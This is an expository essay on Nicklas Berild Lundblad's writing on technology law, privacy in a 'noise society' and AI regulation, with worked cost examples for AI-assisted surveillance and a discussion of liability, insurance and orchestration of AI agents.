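# Nicklas Berild Lundblad's "Unpredictable Patterns" essays on AI and policy

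## The author and the newsletter

Nicklas Berild Lundblad is a Swedish writer and researcher on technology policy. He studied law, informatics and philosophy, then worked in public policy for about two decades, mostly at Google and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Since about 2020 he has written *Unpredictable Patterns*, a Substack newsletter where he has developed many of his ideas on how governments should deal with artificial intelligence. He was interested in how law copes with new technology before he joined Google, and published his first book, *Teknotopier*, in 2000 under the name Nicklas Lundblad.

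### Career

Lundblad holds a bachelor's degree in theoretical philosophy and a master's degree in law from Stockholm University, and a doctorate in informatics from Gothenburg University, according to OECD's *Nicklas Lundblad*. By 1999 he was reporting on American internet policy for the Swedish Office of Science and Technology, which had an office in Menlo Park, California. In 2000 he published a study of American privacy policy in the Nordic yearbook of legal informatics, and in 2006 he became an Eisenhower Fellow. Impact CEE's *Nicklas Lundblad*, a conference biography, lists him as vice president of the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce in 2009.

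He spent 13 years at Google in different roles. For more than five of them he was vice president of public policy and government affairs for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and his last post there was head of global policy planning. He left for Stripe, a payments company, where he led technology policy worldwide, and then went to DeepMind to run its global policy and public affairs. The biographies mostly give lengths of service and omit the dates of each move.

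Lundblad no longer works at Google DeepMind. Quercia, in *Anticipatory Learning and AI*, a notice for an online seminar, introduced him as an independent writer, researcher and public policy expert. Politecnico di Torino's *Anticipatory Learning and AI* (2026) gives the seminar's date as 27 April 2026. *Nicklas Berild Lundblad*, a biography from Biteback Publishing, which published his book *The Future Habit*, puts the DeepMind post in the past tense. Neither the notice nor the biography gives the date he left. He is a senior fellow in the technology policy programme of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, though CEPA's *Nicklas Lundblad* is out of date and still lists him at DeepMind.

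### Company remarks and personal essays

A head of policy at a technology company represents it to governments and advises its executives about them. The Ditchley Foundation's *Owen Larter* shows what the job involves. Larter, who now leads policy at Google DeepMind, helps governments understand and use advanced AI, runs partnerships that speed up its adoption in the public sector, and tries to shape regulation in the United States, Britain and the European Union. He also sits on the board of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that develops ways of testing AI models for risks. Lundblad's job at DeepMind was to build "a mandate for solving intelligence", according to the OECD's *Nicklas Lundblad*, a second profile on the organisation's AI site. This meant winning public and political consent for the company's research. Lundblad also represented business on two OECD expert groups,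 one on AI risk and accountability and the other on AI futures.

A policy chief's public remarks are good evidence of what the company wants officials and the public to hear, but weaker evidence of what the speaker believes, because a policy chief who disagrees with the company's line normally won't say so in public. The same applies to Lundblad's appearance on Google DeepMind's own podcast. In his personal essays, by contrast, he chooses the subject and is solely responsible for the argument.

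The essays also need careful reading, because he wrote many of them while working for companies with a stake in the questions. He sometimes overstates on purpose. He opened one essay from early 2026, listed in Reletter's *Unpredictable Patterns*, by promising "sweeping generalizations" that would make his case as easy as possible to attack. He uses such essays to test ideas, and may hold those ideas less firmly than the prose suggests. The views he has repeated over many years are a better guide to what he thinks, especially those he already held in 2000, before he represented Google's interests.

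### *Teknotopier*

Lundblad's *Teknotopier* (2000) grew out of a seminar on Napster, the music-sharing service, at Timbro, a Swedish free-market think tank that also published the book. Lundblad asks five deliberately naive questions, one per essay: whether anyone can regulate the internet, whether copyright has died, who pays attention to laws at all, whether freedom and privacy need legal protection, and what will become of law. A 2026 English translation, *Technotopias* (2000), covers the introduction and the essay on regulating the internet.

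Lundblad begins that essay by asking what the question means. If it concerns technical standards, the answer has to be yes, because without agreed protocols there would be no internet. If it concerns crime, the answer is again yes, but a state could stop criminals from using the post only by opening every letter, and most citizens would think the drawbacks too great. He argues that lawmakers should aim instead for "functional equivalence", meaning that people obey the law online about as well as they do in other channels. As a thought experiment, he divides the number of illegal acts in a channel by the amount of information it carries, and he doubts that the internet would score much worse than the telephone or the post. This measure favours the internet, because a film takes up vastly more data than a threatening message. A boom in online video would therefore improve the internet's score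 without preventing any offences.

Lundblad is interested in the question as one about power, and asks what happens to a society's ability to set rules as technology makes that society more complex. He distinguishes legislation, which a parliament can always pass, from regulation, by which he means steering that has actual effects. He then lists four things a lawmaker can try to regulate: a technology's introduction into society, its possession, its design and its use.

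Lundblad disagrees with the American media critic Neil Postman, who argued in *Technopoly* that a society's only decision about a technology is whether to admit it. Postman based the argument on a myth in which a god shows inventions to the Egyptian king Thamus for approval. Lundblad replies that this arrangement requires a god, because real information technology spreads without anyone's permission. Encryption came closest to being an exception, because few people had the skill to produce it until Phil Zimmermann released the easy-to-use program Pretty Good Privacy.

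He uses firearms licences as his model for rules on possession. He finds the same approach in the Swedish copyright law of the time, which he says punished people for holding devices made to defeat copy protection and allowed searches of a suspected copier's premises. He thinks piracy is too minor an offence to justify entering someone's home. He makes the law sound harsher than the statutes he quotes. The ban applied to people who held the devices for sale, hire or other gain, and a search required a court to find that the reasons for it outweighed the harm to the person searched.

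His main example of regulating design is key escrow, an American proposal to make anyone who encrypts a message deposit a key that the state can use after a court order. Sweden's Personal Data Act of 1998 regulated design less directly, by requiring security measures appropriate to "the technical possibilities that exist". Those possibilities change constantly, so it is hard to know when one has complied. Use is the hardest of the four to regulate, because it involves far more people and kinds of behaviour than the other three combined. Lundblad believes the list is complete. He argues that a rule about information flows is really a rule about use, or about design where machines communicate with each other.

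Whichever of these a lawmaker picks, it is then hard to find out whether anyone obeys. Lundblad imagines trying to stop unauthorised copies of his own essay. Before jurisdiction becomes an issue, somebody must build a program that can search the whole of a growing web for the text. He generalises this into what he calls the noise theorem: past a system's "noise boundary", an arbitrarily chosen piece of information is always worth less than the time it takes to find it. For a regulator, enforcing a rule can therefore cost more than the rule is worth. By his own rough graph, control of web content would become next to impossible in June 2001.

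Lundblad admits that the theorem is not formal, and he adds in the Swedish original that a system can be hopeless for one searcher and excellent for another, depending on their knowledge and tools. That qualification has held up better than the date. Better tools lower *c* even as the amount of information grows, and search engines and automatic matching of uploads have since made the first step of his thought experiment routine on large platforms. He later based his thesis about a "noise society" on the same underlying idea that abundance limits control.

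New technology also multiplies the things people can do. A lawyer applies a rule by describing an act and asking whether the rule covers it. As new kinds of act keep appearing, there are more and more cases where the rule only seems to apply. Legislators hope the growth will level off so that they can regulate an area once. Lundblad saw no sign of levelling off, since people in 2000 were already using mobile phones to trade shares and read the news.

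Enforcement also depends on a "point of responsibility", someone the state can hold to account. He retells a story he heard from Peter Harter at a conference in Berkeley in March 1999. The French government had asked for a back door in SSL, the protocol that Netscape's web browser used to encrypt traffic. Harter explained that Netscape could add one to its own version, but that an open-source collective developed the protocol and each website chose which version to run. Harter said someone would soon produce a version without the back door, and the websites would prefer it. The French reportedly withdrew the request.

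This part of the argument has held up only partly. Much of what people do online later moved to a handful of large companies, which gave governments the accountable parties that Lundblad had found missing. He later worked for one of these companies for 13 years. In the book's final essay, he does consider this possibility, warning that a company with a software monopoly could build its own rules and back doors into its products. He cites a registration program in Windows 98 that sent information to Microsoft without the customer's knowledge. He trusted alert individuals to resist, as they had in that case.

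Lawmaking is also slow, partly by design. Lundblad proposes a mock law of nature that writing rules for a phenomenon always takes longer than the phenomenon takes to become something else. His example is a Swedish act of 1998 on electronic bulletin boards, the message systems that preceded the web. Their use was already declining when the act came into force, but its definition was so broad that it also covered many websites and obliged their owners to keep an overview of everything users posted. As far as he knew, nobody had ever applied the act. Lundblad considers a law that applies too broadly more dangerous than one that is merely out of date, because it makes entrepreneurs hesitate.

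Lundblad still concludes that the internet can be regulated "if we want". He suggests that modern societies have become "cymbiocracies", so interwoven with technology that they could not survive without it, and that the more they depend on it, the less they can control it. But communication technology also moves power from the state to the individual, so people cannot prevent their own gain in power. He rejects both Postman's pessimism and the optimism of the internet activist John Perry Barlow, because each assumes that technology fixes the outcome. In his "technotopian" view, technology gives people room to act, and they decide what to do with it.

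The weak point is the word "we", because the regulator is a state or a company for most of the essay but a mass of individuals at the end, with no account of how they would agree on a rule or enforce it. In one sketch from the final essay, a legislature could pass a few clear privacy rules and publish a free program that helps people protect themselves, and volunteers could then improve the program, and even the rules, as an open-source project. In another, traders could develop their own rules, as the auction site eBay did when it reduced fraud by letting buyers and sellers review each other. Lundblad doubts the American law professor Lawrence Lessig's prediction that commerce would lead to an internet built for regulation. He objects that somebody would have to regulate the network in order to rebuild it that way, and he expects separate zones with different rules instead.

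### The newsletter

*Unpredictable Patterns* most likely began in 2020, since its front page listed it as five years old in April 2026 and the newsletter directory Reletter listed it as six years old in June. By then Lundblad had published 178 posts, including regular letters numbered up to 154. The letters came out about once a fortnight on average, although he sent one every week in the early summer of 2025. The other posts are talks, longer essays and occasionally software, such as a tool for searching the interests and connections of British members of parliament.

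Lundblad's recent letters open with "Dear reader" and a few lines on where or when he is writing, for example between trains or at the end of the Easter holiday. He writes most of them alone, but he co-wrote one with Yannis Mastrogeorgiou on what Aristotle can teach about the limits of artificial intelligence, and another with Dyuti Pandya, an analyst at the European Centre for International Political Economy, on market structure, innovation and regulation. He describes *Unpredictable Patterns* as unstructured learning about a wide variety of subjects that all help in understanding the world by "providing new lenses".

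Lundblad now writes mostly about AI in *Unpredictable Patterns*. Of the nine numbered letters he lists from May to July 2025, six name AI in the title or subtitle. A seventh, on "regulating orchestration", is about how to write rules once AI "models" are no longer the right thing to regulate. The other two are about the return of filing and a shift towards national security. In the same period he posted a talk in Swedish on national sovereignty and AI, given at Almedalen, Sweden's yearly gathering of politicians and lobbyists.

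## Privacy and law when information is abundant, 2004 to 2025

In *Teknotopier*, Lundblad argued that abundant information makes rules expensive to enforce. Four years later, he applied the same reasoning to surveillance in *Privacy in the Noise Society* (2004), published in *Scandinavian Studies in Law*. He claimed that no state has the resources to control a whole population through personal data, because there is too much data to process and too little time to make sense of it. *New paper on collective vs. individual expectation of privacy* (McCullagh, 2004), a note McCullagh sent to his mailing list about an earlier workshop version, gives Lundblad's affiliation as the Swedish Chamber of Commerce, so he was not writing as a technology company's policy chief.

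### The cost of watching everyone

According to Lundblad, people who fear total surveillance assume that the state can afford to collect and structure the data, which he calls the assumption of cost efficiency. They also assume that the data are accurate, deep and durable enough to control people with, which he calls the assumption of data quality. A state that acted on stale data could still oppress its citizens, but he thinks it would be "a random, inaccurate dictatorship" and nothing like Orwell's Big Brother.

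Some states might collect data mainly to frighten people. Accuracy would hardly matter as long as citizens believed the state knew everything about them. Lundblad expects such a state to fail even sooner, because its officials would make serious mistakes by trusting bad data and people would soon discover that its threats were empty.

Lundblad works out the costs by dividing an invasion of privacy into four stages. Someone collects data about a person, structures the data into information, interprets the information to gain knowledge, and may then disseminate that knowledge. Collection costs probably rise in proportion to the number of people watched. Structuring costs rise faster, because the state also has to map how people are related. Interpretation requires surveillance officers, whose cost is "not easily reduced by technological innovation". The state must also store everything and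 convert old formats, so a state that began surveillance in the early 1970s would have been struggling with obsolete machines by 2004. Lundblad adds that there would be an indirect cost, because inventors and entrepreneurs would lose their incentive to create anything if others could watch and copy them.

These costs lead to what he calls the privacy border, the point at which the cost of control grows so quickly that the state cannot control more people. Two developments affect this border. New technology creates new kinds of personal data, such as the location of a mobile phone, while the growth of information makes it costly to gather data on any one individual.

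Lundblad gives no figures, so he cannot say where the border lies. The steep rise in costs depends mostly on the cost of mapping relationships. Ten million people form about 50 trillion possible pairs, but most of those pairs never meet. If each person has 200 contacts worth recording, the state has to map about one billion links, a number that grows only in proportion to the population. A state with twice the budget could then watch about twice as many people. Its budget would still set a limit, but costs would not suddenly soar.

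Lundblad thinks the harm to privacy stays low until somebody interprets the information, because only humans can invade each other's privacy in a meaningful way. One could instead hold that each of the four stages does equal damage, or that privacy is lost as soon as collection begins. Lundblad goes further when he answers objections later in the article, counting only interpretation by a human as an invasion, a view he had earlier called extreme.

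### Anyone, but not everyone

Lundblad thinks a society with strong privacy for all is also too expensive to last. Companies have to adapt their systems to privacy law and answer requests for data, and somebody has to pay for protective technology. He cites the American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, who pointed out that people often use privacy to conceal unflattering facts. Lundblad also expects more crime and fraud where secrecy goes to extremes.

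He concludes that people live in a mixture of the two, in which a determined snooper can map any one person but nobody can map the whole population. A population as a whole can expect not to be mapped, which he calls a high collective expectation of privacy. A person whom somebody has singled out can expect very little. Combining the two expectations gives four kinds of society:

| | High individual expectation | Low individual expectation |
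|---|---|---|
| **High collective expectation** | Privacy society | Noise society |
| **Low collective expectation** | Ant hills, hive minds and "statistical societies" | Surveillance society |

The bottom-left box is there mainly for completeness. Lundblad's examples include the Borg in *Star Trek*, who have excellent privacy as individuals because people are interested in them only as a collective.

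Lundblad takes the word "noise" from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, where it means anything that distorts a message on its way to the receiver. In an invasion of privacy, the snooper is the receiver. Noise can take the form of too much data to collect, records that contradict each other when the snooper tries to structure them, or finished information that clashes with what the snooper already believes. It can therefore be well-organised false information as well as clutter. In his view, someone who gathers only falsehoods has not invaded anybody's privacy, though publishing them might be libel.

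He advises people to avoid attention. He recommends hiding messages in what looks like spam, because encryption in 2004 signalled that the sender had something to hide. A person who objects to a census should fill it in with slightly wrong answers, without protesting. He also proposes "Jante-technologies", named after the Law of Jante, the novelist Aksel Sandemose's rule that you should not believe you are somebody. One would keep a user's e-mail traffic close to the statistical average, and another would generate thousands of altered copies of a web page so that search engines could not identify the original.

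Lundblad recognised that the advice on encryption depended on conditions at the time. He made an exception for online shopping, where encryption was already normal, and noted that cryptography would become more important if more people used it. Web browsers and messaging services have since made encryption routine, so using it no longer singles anyone out.

### The Boyer case and the law of personal data

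Noise does not protect someone whom a particular person is looking for. Lundblad illustrates this with the killing of Amy Boyer in New Hampshire. A stalker, Liam Youens, bought her personal data from Docusearch, an online information agency, murdered her on 15 October 1999, and then killed himself. He had described his intentions on a public web page, which the company could have found with a quick search for his name.

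Boyer's family sued, and in February 2003 the New Hampshire Supreme Court held that investigators owe "reasonable care" to the people whose data they sell to clients, because stalking and identity theft are foreseeable. The court thought this especially true when the investigator knows neither the client nor the client's purpose.

Lundblad uses the ruling to revive an idea from Swedish debate. After the EU adopted its data protection directive in 1995, some Swedish lawyers wanted the law to prohibit abuse of personal data instead of regulating every use. Abuse proved hard to define, which hindered the proposal. The Boyer ruling suggested a way around this problem by requiring whoever passes on information to find out, as far as possible, what the recipient will do with it. Lundblad calls this only a starting point. It suits a broker who sells one person's address to one customer, but it helps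 less when a company or a state analyses its own records, because nobody discloses anything to a client.

He then reviews the OECD's privacy principles, which have shaped data protection law since 1980. He would apply the principle of data quality more strictly, because having to check every record would discourage collection. He would keep the principles that collectors should be open about their practices and accountable for them, since somebody must bear the duty of care. Limits on collection matter less to him, because the internet is already full of personal data. He also gives less weight to the rules that collectors must state a purpose and obtain consent for other uses, because following either rule may bring collectors into contact with the individual. He thinks the right to see and correct one's own data is harmful in a noise society, because anyone who uses it stands out.

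These choices conflict in places. A collector who has to verify each record must look more closely at each person, and Lundblad wants people to avoid that attention. He also plays down the requirement to keep data secure, arguing that insecure systems might simply add to the noise. But a stolen customer register is already structured, so the thief has less work to do. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* warns that AI systems such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos find software flaws faster and could expose central stores of personal data. Weak security then gives thieves an easy way to get information about many people at once.

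### Objections and replies

Lundblad lists five objections to his own argument, the most serious being that technology will wipe out the cost of noise. He accepts that it will make collecting and disseminating cheaper, and probably structuring too. He is less sure about interpreting, because better software does not give people more time to read the results. The one way he sees around this limit is to automate control itself. The result would be a "big box society", where computers control humans, rather than a big brother society, where humans control humans with the help of computers. This required artificial intelligence that did not exist in 2004. It would also require different laws, about how engineers build such systems and how far computers may make decisions based on personal information.

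A critic could also object that there is no evidence surveillance societies are unstable. Lundblad replies that nobody has seen one arise, despite decades of technical progress, and asks those who disagree for another explanation. East Germany is an awkward case for him because its Ministry for State Security lasted four decades and employed about 90,000 people full time in a country of some 16 million. The ministry never knew everything about everyone, and it eventually collapsed with the state, but it shows how much a government may be willing to spend on surveillance.

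Lundblad concedes more to the objection that perfect surveillance was never the real danger, and that people may worry instead about the "little brothers", the many businesses that gradually wear privacy away by collecting data. He calls this a valid point and says only that understanding the costs should help those who want to resist. He answers the complaint that a noise society would be horrible by saying that he is describing it, not recommending it. This is only partly true, since he also recommends software that would make more noise.

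The last objection comes from the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, who argued that companies erode privacy because personal data let them charge each customer a different price. If the profits are large enough, they will pay to filter out the noise. Lundblad answers that such pricing can exist in a noise society, because he claims only that invasions of privacy become more costly and are unlikely to support a dictatorship. But he also predicts that cost will keep businesses from knowing each customer in great detail. Online advertising has since provided evidence against that prediction, because software can build and use a profile that no employee reads.

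### Reading ten million files

The thesis depends mainly on the cost of interpretation, and language models can now do much of the interpreting. A hypothetical country of 10 million people, about as many as Sweden, with a 30,000-word file on each of them, illustrates the difference in cost. An officer reads a file in two hours and costs $50 an hour. A language model reads the same file as about 40,000 tokens, the word fragments that such models process, and writes a 1,000-token summary. The assumed price is $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written.

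| Illustrative calculation | Officers | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| One file | $100 | 4.5 cents |
| All 10 million files, once | $1 billion | $450,000 |
| All files, every month for a year | $12 billion | $5.4 million |

The prices are round assumptions, but the result does not depend on their exact values. If the model cost ten times as much as assumed, one reading of the whole population would still cost $4.5 million, less than half a percent of what the officers would cost.

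By the figures in the officers' column, reading every file once would take 12,500 officers working 1,600 hours each for a year, well within what East Germany was willing to pay for. Reading every file monthly would take 150,000. Lundblad was therefore right that the need for human interpretation limited continuous surveillance of everybody, though a determined state could have afforded to read everyone's file occasionally. A language model could do even the monthly reading cheaply.

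Checking the model's results would cost far more than its first pass. Suppose the state is looking for 1,000 people, and the model finds them all but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The list would contain about 101,000 names, 99% of them people of no interest. Having officers read those files would cost about $10 million. Lundblad's assumption about data quality thus holds up better than his assumption about cost. Errors still make control expensive, at least for a state that cares whether it has the right person. A state that does not care could act on the whole list, and would come close to his inaccurate dictatorship.

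The calculation also leaves out the work of gathering the data and linking the records to the right people, which laws, passwords and encryption can make harder. Much of the gathering already happens for commercial reasons. *AI Further Erodes Privacy* (2025), a note from Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight unit, describes companies that collect personal data, often without users' informed consent, and use AI to interpret it and draw inferences.

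The thesis still holds for individuals, since a person whom somebody has singled out is easier to map than ever. The claim that a whole society escapes mapping no longer follows from the effort of reading so much data. Whether it escapes now depends much more on who can get the data and what the law allows them to do with it. The advice to blend in is also weaker. Lundblad wrote that noise protects only against people who do not know whom they are looking for, but a model that reads every file can search for a description, such as everyone who seems likely to organise a strike, without starting from a name.

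Limits on collection therefore matter more than Lundblad allowed in 2004. He could give them less weight because most of what a state collected would go unread. Once reading takes little effort, a machine may interpret anything a state stores. Lundblad would have called this the big box society, and he was right that it needs rules for the machines themselves. He still left open whether an interpretation that no human sees counts as an invasion of privacy. On his strict definition, a computer could deny someone a loan or a passport without invading their privacy, which suggests that the definition is too narrow.

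### Later revisions

The 2004 article ended with a question about how to balance free speech, copyright and privacy in a noise society. Lundblad kept the term for his doctoral thesis, *Law in a Noise Society*, which he defended at the University of Gothenburg on 20 February 2008.

By the following year he had changed his mind about some of the remedies. In the Timbro report *Tre reformer för offentlighetsprincipen i informationssamhället* ("three reforms of the principle of public access in the information society"), Lundblad (2009) wanted to help journalists by making Swedish public records much easier to search. He had begun to see noise as a problem, because a skilful official could let an embarrassing document disappear in the mass of information instead of classifying it. But better search would also let anyone type in a private citizen's name and trace everything about that person,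 which he thought would make Orwell's surveillance state look benign.

He therefore proposed a "private identity". Any citizen could apply to the tax agency for one, and authorities would then refuse to release that person's data unless the requester showed a clear public interest. He also wanted public databases to regularly delete old personal information, with time capsules for records that later generations might need, such as evidence of forced sterilisations. Most importantly, he asked why the state should collect the information at all, and suggested cutting the average Swede's presence in public registers by 25%.

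This nearly reverses Lundblad's position of 2004, when he treated limits on collection as less important and warned people against asserting their rights. His draft law of 2009 would even have required the tax agency to keep a register of everyone who applied for a private identity, which by his earlier reasoning is a list of people worth watching. The change makes sense if search was making things easier to find, although Lundblad did not present it as a correction of the earlier article.

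He returned to these subjects in three letters of *Unpredictable Patterns* in May and June 2025. Number 119, "Future privacies on the way to AGI" (17 May), offered predictions and scenarios for data protection. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Number 122, "The return of filing" (8 June), was subtitled "Structure, search, cost and recorded societies". In number 125, "AI in the noise society" (28 June), he applied his old term to culture and authorship and called for more thought about moral rights, which in copyright law are an author's rights to be named as the creator of a work and to object when others distort it.

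Lundblad set out his recent view of privacy law in an essay for CEPA, written after he left Google DeepMind. He recalls that the first data protection laws, beginning with Sweden's in 1973, addressed the danger of a state that combined its databases. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016, still covers all collection and use of personal data. He wants the law to focus instead on harm to individual autonomy, and he rejects two of the GDPR's central principles, collecting as little data as possible and collecting it only for a purpose specified in advance. He argues that AI can discover useful things in data collected for other purposes, so the law must now weigh knowledge against ignorance.

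Lundblad's conclusion is similar to the one he reached in 2004, but he then thought collection was fairly harmless because nobody could read all the data, whereas he now wants more of it because machines can. Abuse is still hard to define. He distinguishes data that produce knowledge from data used to predict and manipulate people, but the same data can do both. A genetic database may help doctors prevent a disease and also help insurers avoid people likely to get it. Lundblad raises this example but leaves the question open. Since it is often impossible to know in advance how data will be used, a law that waits for clear harm may come too late for the people in the database.

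European lawmakers have moved somewhat toward Lundblad's position. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus" to simplify the GDPR and the EU's AI Act. Jahangir's *What Is Europe Trying to Achieve With Its Omnibus and Sovereignty Push?* (2025) reports strong criticism from civil society groups. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, calls the proposal constructive but asks lawmakers to clarify it and ensure it does not hurt smaller businesses. The paper starts from the premise that data protection and AI innovation are not inherently in conflict, and cites privacy-enhancing technologies as one area where they are compatible. If that is right, lawmakers may be able to get much of the knowledge Lundblad wants while keeping limits on data collection.

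## How to regulate AI: from Google DeepMind to the essays of 2025

Lundblad wants privacy law to target harm, and he said something similar about AI as a whole while he was director of public policy at Google DeepMind. He explained his approach to the mathematician Hannah Fry on the company's podcast, in an episode released on 5 December 2024.

### Harm reduction

In Google DeepMind's episode *The Balancing Act* (2024), Lundblad called for adaptable rules and evidence-based policy. According to Google DeepMind's summary, he stressed how hard it is to weigh risk against reward in a new technology, and he favoured "harm reduction rather than outright bans". Harm reduction is a term from public health. A clinic that hands out clean needles accepts that some people will inject drugs and tries to keep them from catching diseases. The equivalent for AI is to let people use the technology and concentrate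 on limiting the damage.

European lawmakers had based their rules on risk. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few uses as an "unacceptable risk", such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It places strict duties on high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, and few or none on most everyday uses. In the United States, presidents since 1981 have required most federal agencies to weigh the costs of a major new rule against its benefits.

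Suppose a hospital's AI tool reads a million scans, missing 100 tumours that doctors would have caught and finding 300 that they would have missed. A European regulator would probably class the tool as high-risk because of its purpose, whatever its results. An American regulator would start from the net gain of 200 patients and ask whether a safeguard would save enough of the 100 whose tumours were missed to justify its cost. Lundblad considers reward as well as risk, which is closer to the American method. That method works well for scans, because the tumours can be counted, but it works badly for harms that have never happened.

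A developer also cannot prove in advance that a system is safe. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, a statistician can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about three times in 10,000. A service that answers 100 million questions a day could therefore still fail about 30,000 times a day. The tests also have to resemble real use, which keeps changing after release. These limits are a good argument for adaptable rules, but they also mean that some of the evidence lawmakers are supposed to act on will come from harm that people have already suffered.

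Somebody outside the companies has to be able to gather the rest of the evidence. Britain and the United States each announced a government institute for testing advanced models in November 2023, but both institutes relied largely on developers for voluntary access. A company that asks for evidence-based rules while holding most of the evidence can strongly influence when those rules are made.

### Models or uses

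Lundblad's 2024 focus on regulating use is in some tension with *Teknotopier*, where he called use the hardest thing to regulate. The reason to focus on use anyway is that a model harms nobody until someone uses it. Kim (2023) makes this argument in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, and adds that the main difficulty for courts is the number of people whose conduct contributes to an injury. Rules about specific uses, such as medical advice or lending, can also draw on what doctors and bank supervisors already know.

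*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) criticises the AI Act for trying to prevent harm in advance, and argues that liability should be the main instrument instead. Liability is attractive, according to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, because lawmakers who set rules in advance need to know which precautions work, and in a young field they often don't. A court decides after the harm, when it has more facts, and the compensation it orders increases with the damage.

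The case against waiting is strongest for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Lundblad and Fry discussed frontier models for nearly eight minutes, longer than any other topic. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a penalty after the attack comes too late, and the attacker already intended to break the law. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall them. And if a developer supplies 10,000 businesses, it can fix a flaw in the model once, while a rule about uses leaves each business to discover the flaw and work around it.

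Rules about uses also suit developers, because such rules put much of the work on hospitals, banks and other customers. Google would still have to do some of it, because it also puts its models into its own products. But a Google DeepMind executive who argues for harm reduction is arguing for an arrangement that leaves Google DeepMind with little of the work. The argument may still be right, but it needs support from people who do not build models.

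In *Teknotopier*, Lundblad found that the internet lacked a "point of responsibility." One argument for regulating AI models is that theirs is easy to find, since only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model and regulators know who they are.

The AI Act already contains some rules of this kind, which lawmakers added after ChatGPT appeared. Article 55 requires the providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that this duty depends on a single definition whose scope is uncertain. Lawmakers who regulate models therefore still have to define harm, but they can learn about a dangerous model before thousands of businesses depend on it.

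Regulating how AI is used works better than regulating models when injuries are frequent, limited and possible to compensate, because regulators can learn from cases. But if one failure could be enormous and permanent, the state has to examine the model before such a failure happens.

### Liability and insurance

If a state mostly waits for harm before it acts, it has to decide who pays for that harm. Lundblad took up this question in number 120 of *Unpredictable Patterns*, "The varieties of AI-liability" (24 May 2025). The subtitle lists "a CDA 230 for AI", the many possible liability regimes, and the redesign of legal insurance. The first would be a legal shield for AI companies, which Lundblad lists as one possibility among several, not necessarily as a recommendation.

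CDA 230 is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 American law that generally protects online platforms from lawsuits over what other people post. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* explains that Meta is generally not liable if a user posts illegal speech that incites violence. The user is still liable. A chatbot composes its own answers, so protecting its developer from lawsuits could leave someone harmed by those answers with nobody to sue.

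American Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI* describes whether Section 230 already covers such answers as unsettled. Public Knowledge's *Sorry Sydney* argues that it does not and should not, because companies would profit from a barely tested technology while everyone else bore the harm from its mistakes. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* adds that no American law protects software in general from liability, and that ordinary tort law applies unless a statute excludes it. On that view, a CDA 230 for AI would be a new privilege.

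A liability shield has some merit, because a developer cannot check every answer in advance, just as a platform cannot read every post, and fear of lawsuits might keep useful medical or legal help off the market. But a shield also removes a reason for the developer to take care. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $500 million accident from 2% to 1%. It prevents $5 million of expected harm, so society should want it.

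| Developer's position | Expected saving from the safeguard | Worth $2 million to the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Liable for all harm and able to pay | $5 million | Yes |
| Liable, but owns only $100 million | $1 million | No |
| Shielded from liability | Nothing | No |

A small company with a dangerous product behaves much like a shielded one, because it cannot lose more than it owns. Insurance could solve this, because an insurer who covers the full $500 million has reason to charge less to a developer who buys the safeguard. But the insurer has to know that the safeguard halves the risk. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) reports that insurers lack reliable data on AI incidents and fear very large losses. Anthropic is reportedly paying part of a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds.

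Some insurers would rather leave the market. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for permission to limit their cover for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents. It also describes Wolf River Electric, a solar company that sued Google for $110 million over false search results, which the company says cost it $24 million in sales in 2024. Insurance could plausibly cover a dispute of this size, since a court can examine lost contracts and insurers can learn from similar claims.

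A catastrophe does not produce such a series of claims. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that liability and insurance can do enough to make AI safe. They note that California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, relies on reporting and limits financial penalties to $1 million, whereas an earlier bill that the governor vetoed would have made companies liable for harm.

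Lawyers also disagree about how a victim should prove a case. Because it is hard to see why a model produced an answer, many scholars would make commercial suppliers pay even without proof of a fault. Geistfeld objects in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that the standard theory biases the analysis towards that result. In a letter to congressional leaders posted on the Institute for Law & AI's website, the signatories want Congress to treat AI systems as products, to let a victim recover the whole loss from any one of the companies responsible, and to state that Section 230 does not apply to generative AI.

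### Regulating orchestration

Finding the responsible company is harder when several models, tools and people do a task together, an arrangement Lundblad calls orchestration. In the subtitle of number 124, "Regulating orchestration" (22 June 2025), he proposes to preserve human judgment, to abandon "the ontology of 'models'" and to track new patterns of orchestration as they emerge. An ontology is a list of what one takes to exist, so he means that lawmakers should stop assuming that AI consists of separate models.

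A purchasing system shows why this might matter. One model plans an order, another compares suppliers, a payment tool sends the money, and a manager approves anything above €500. If the company raises that limit to €50,000, the system becomes much more dangerous even though neither model has changed. Reliability also depends on how the parts are arranged. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, the task succeeds about 90% of the time. If a check catches and corrects nine in ten errors, the task succeeds about 99% of the time. This assumes that errors are independent, which is optimistic if the checker is a copy of the model.

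Later work by legal scholars supports Lundblad's diagnosis. Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, argue that oversight has to shift towards "the orchestration layer", because agents that plan and act across outside systems create new risks when they interact. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find that the AI Act faces serious obstacles in regulating agents because lawmakers wrote it before agents were widely used.

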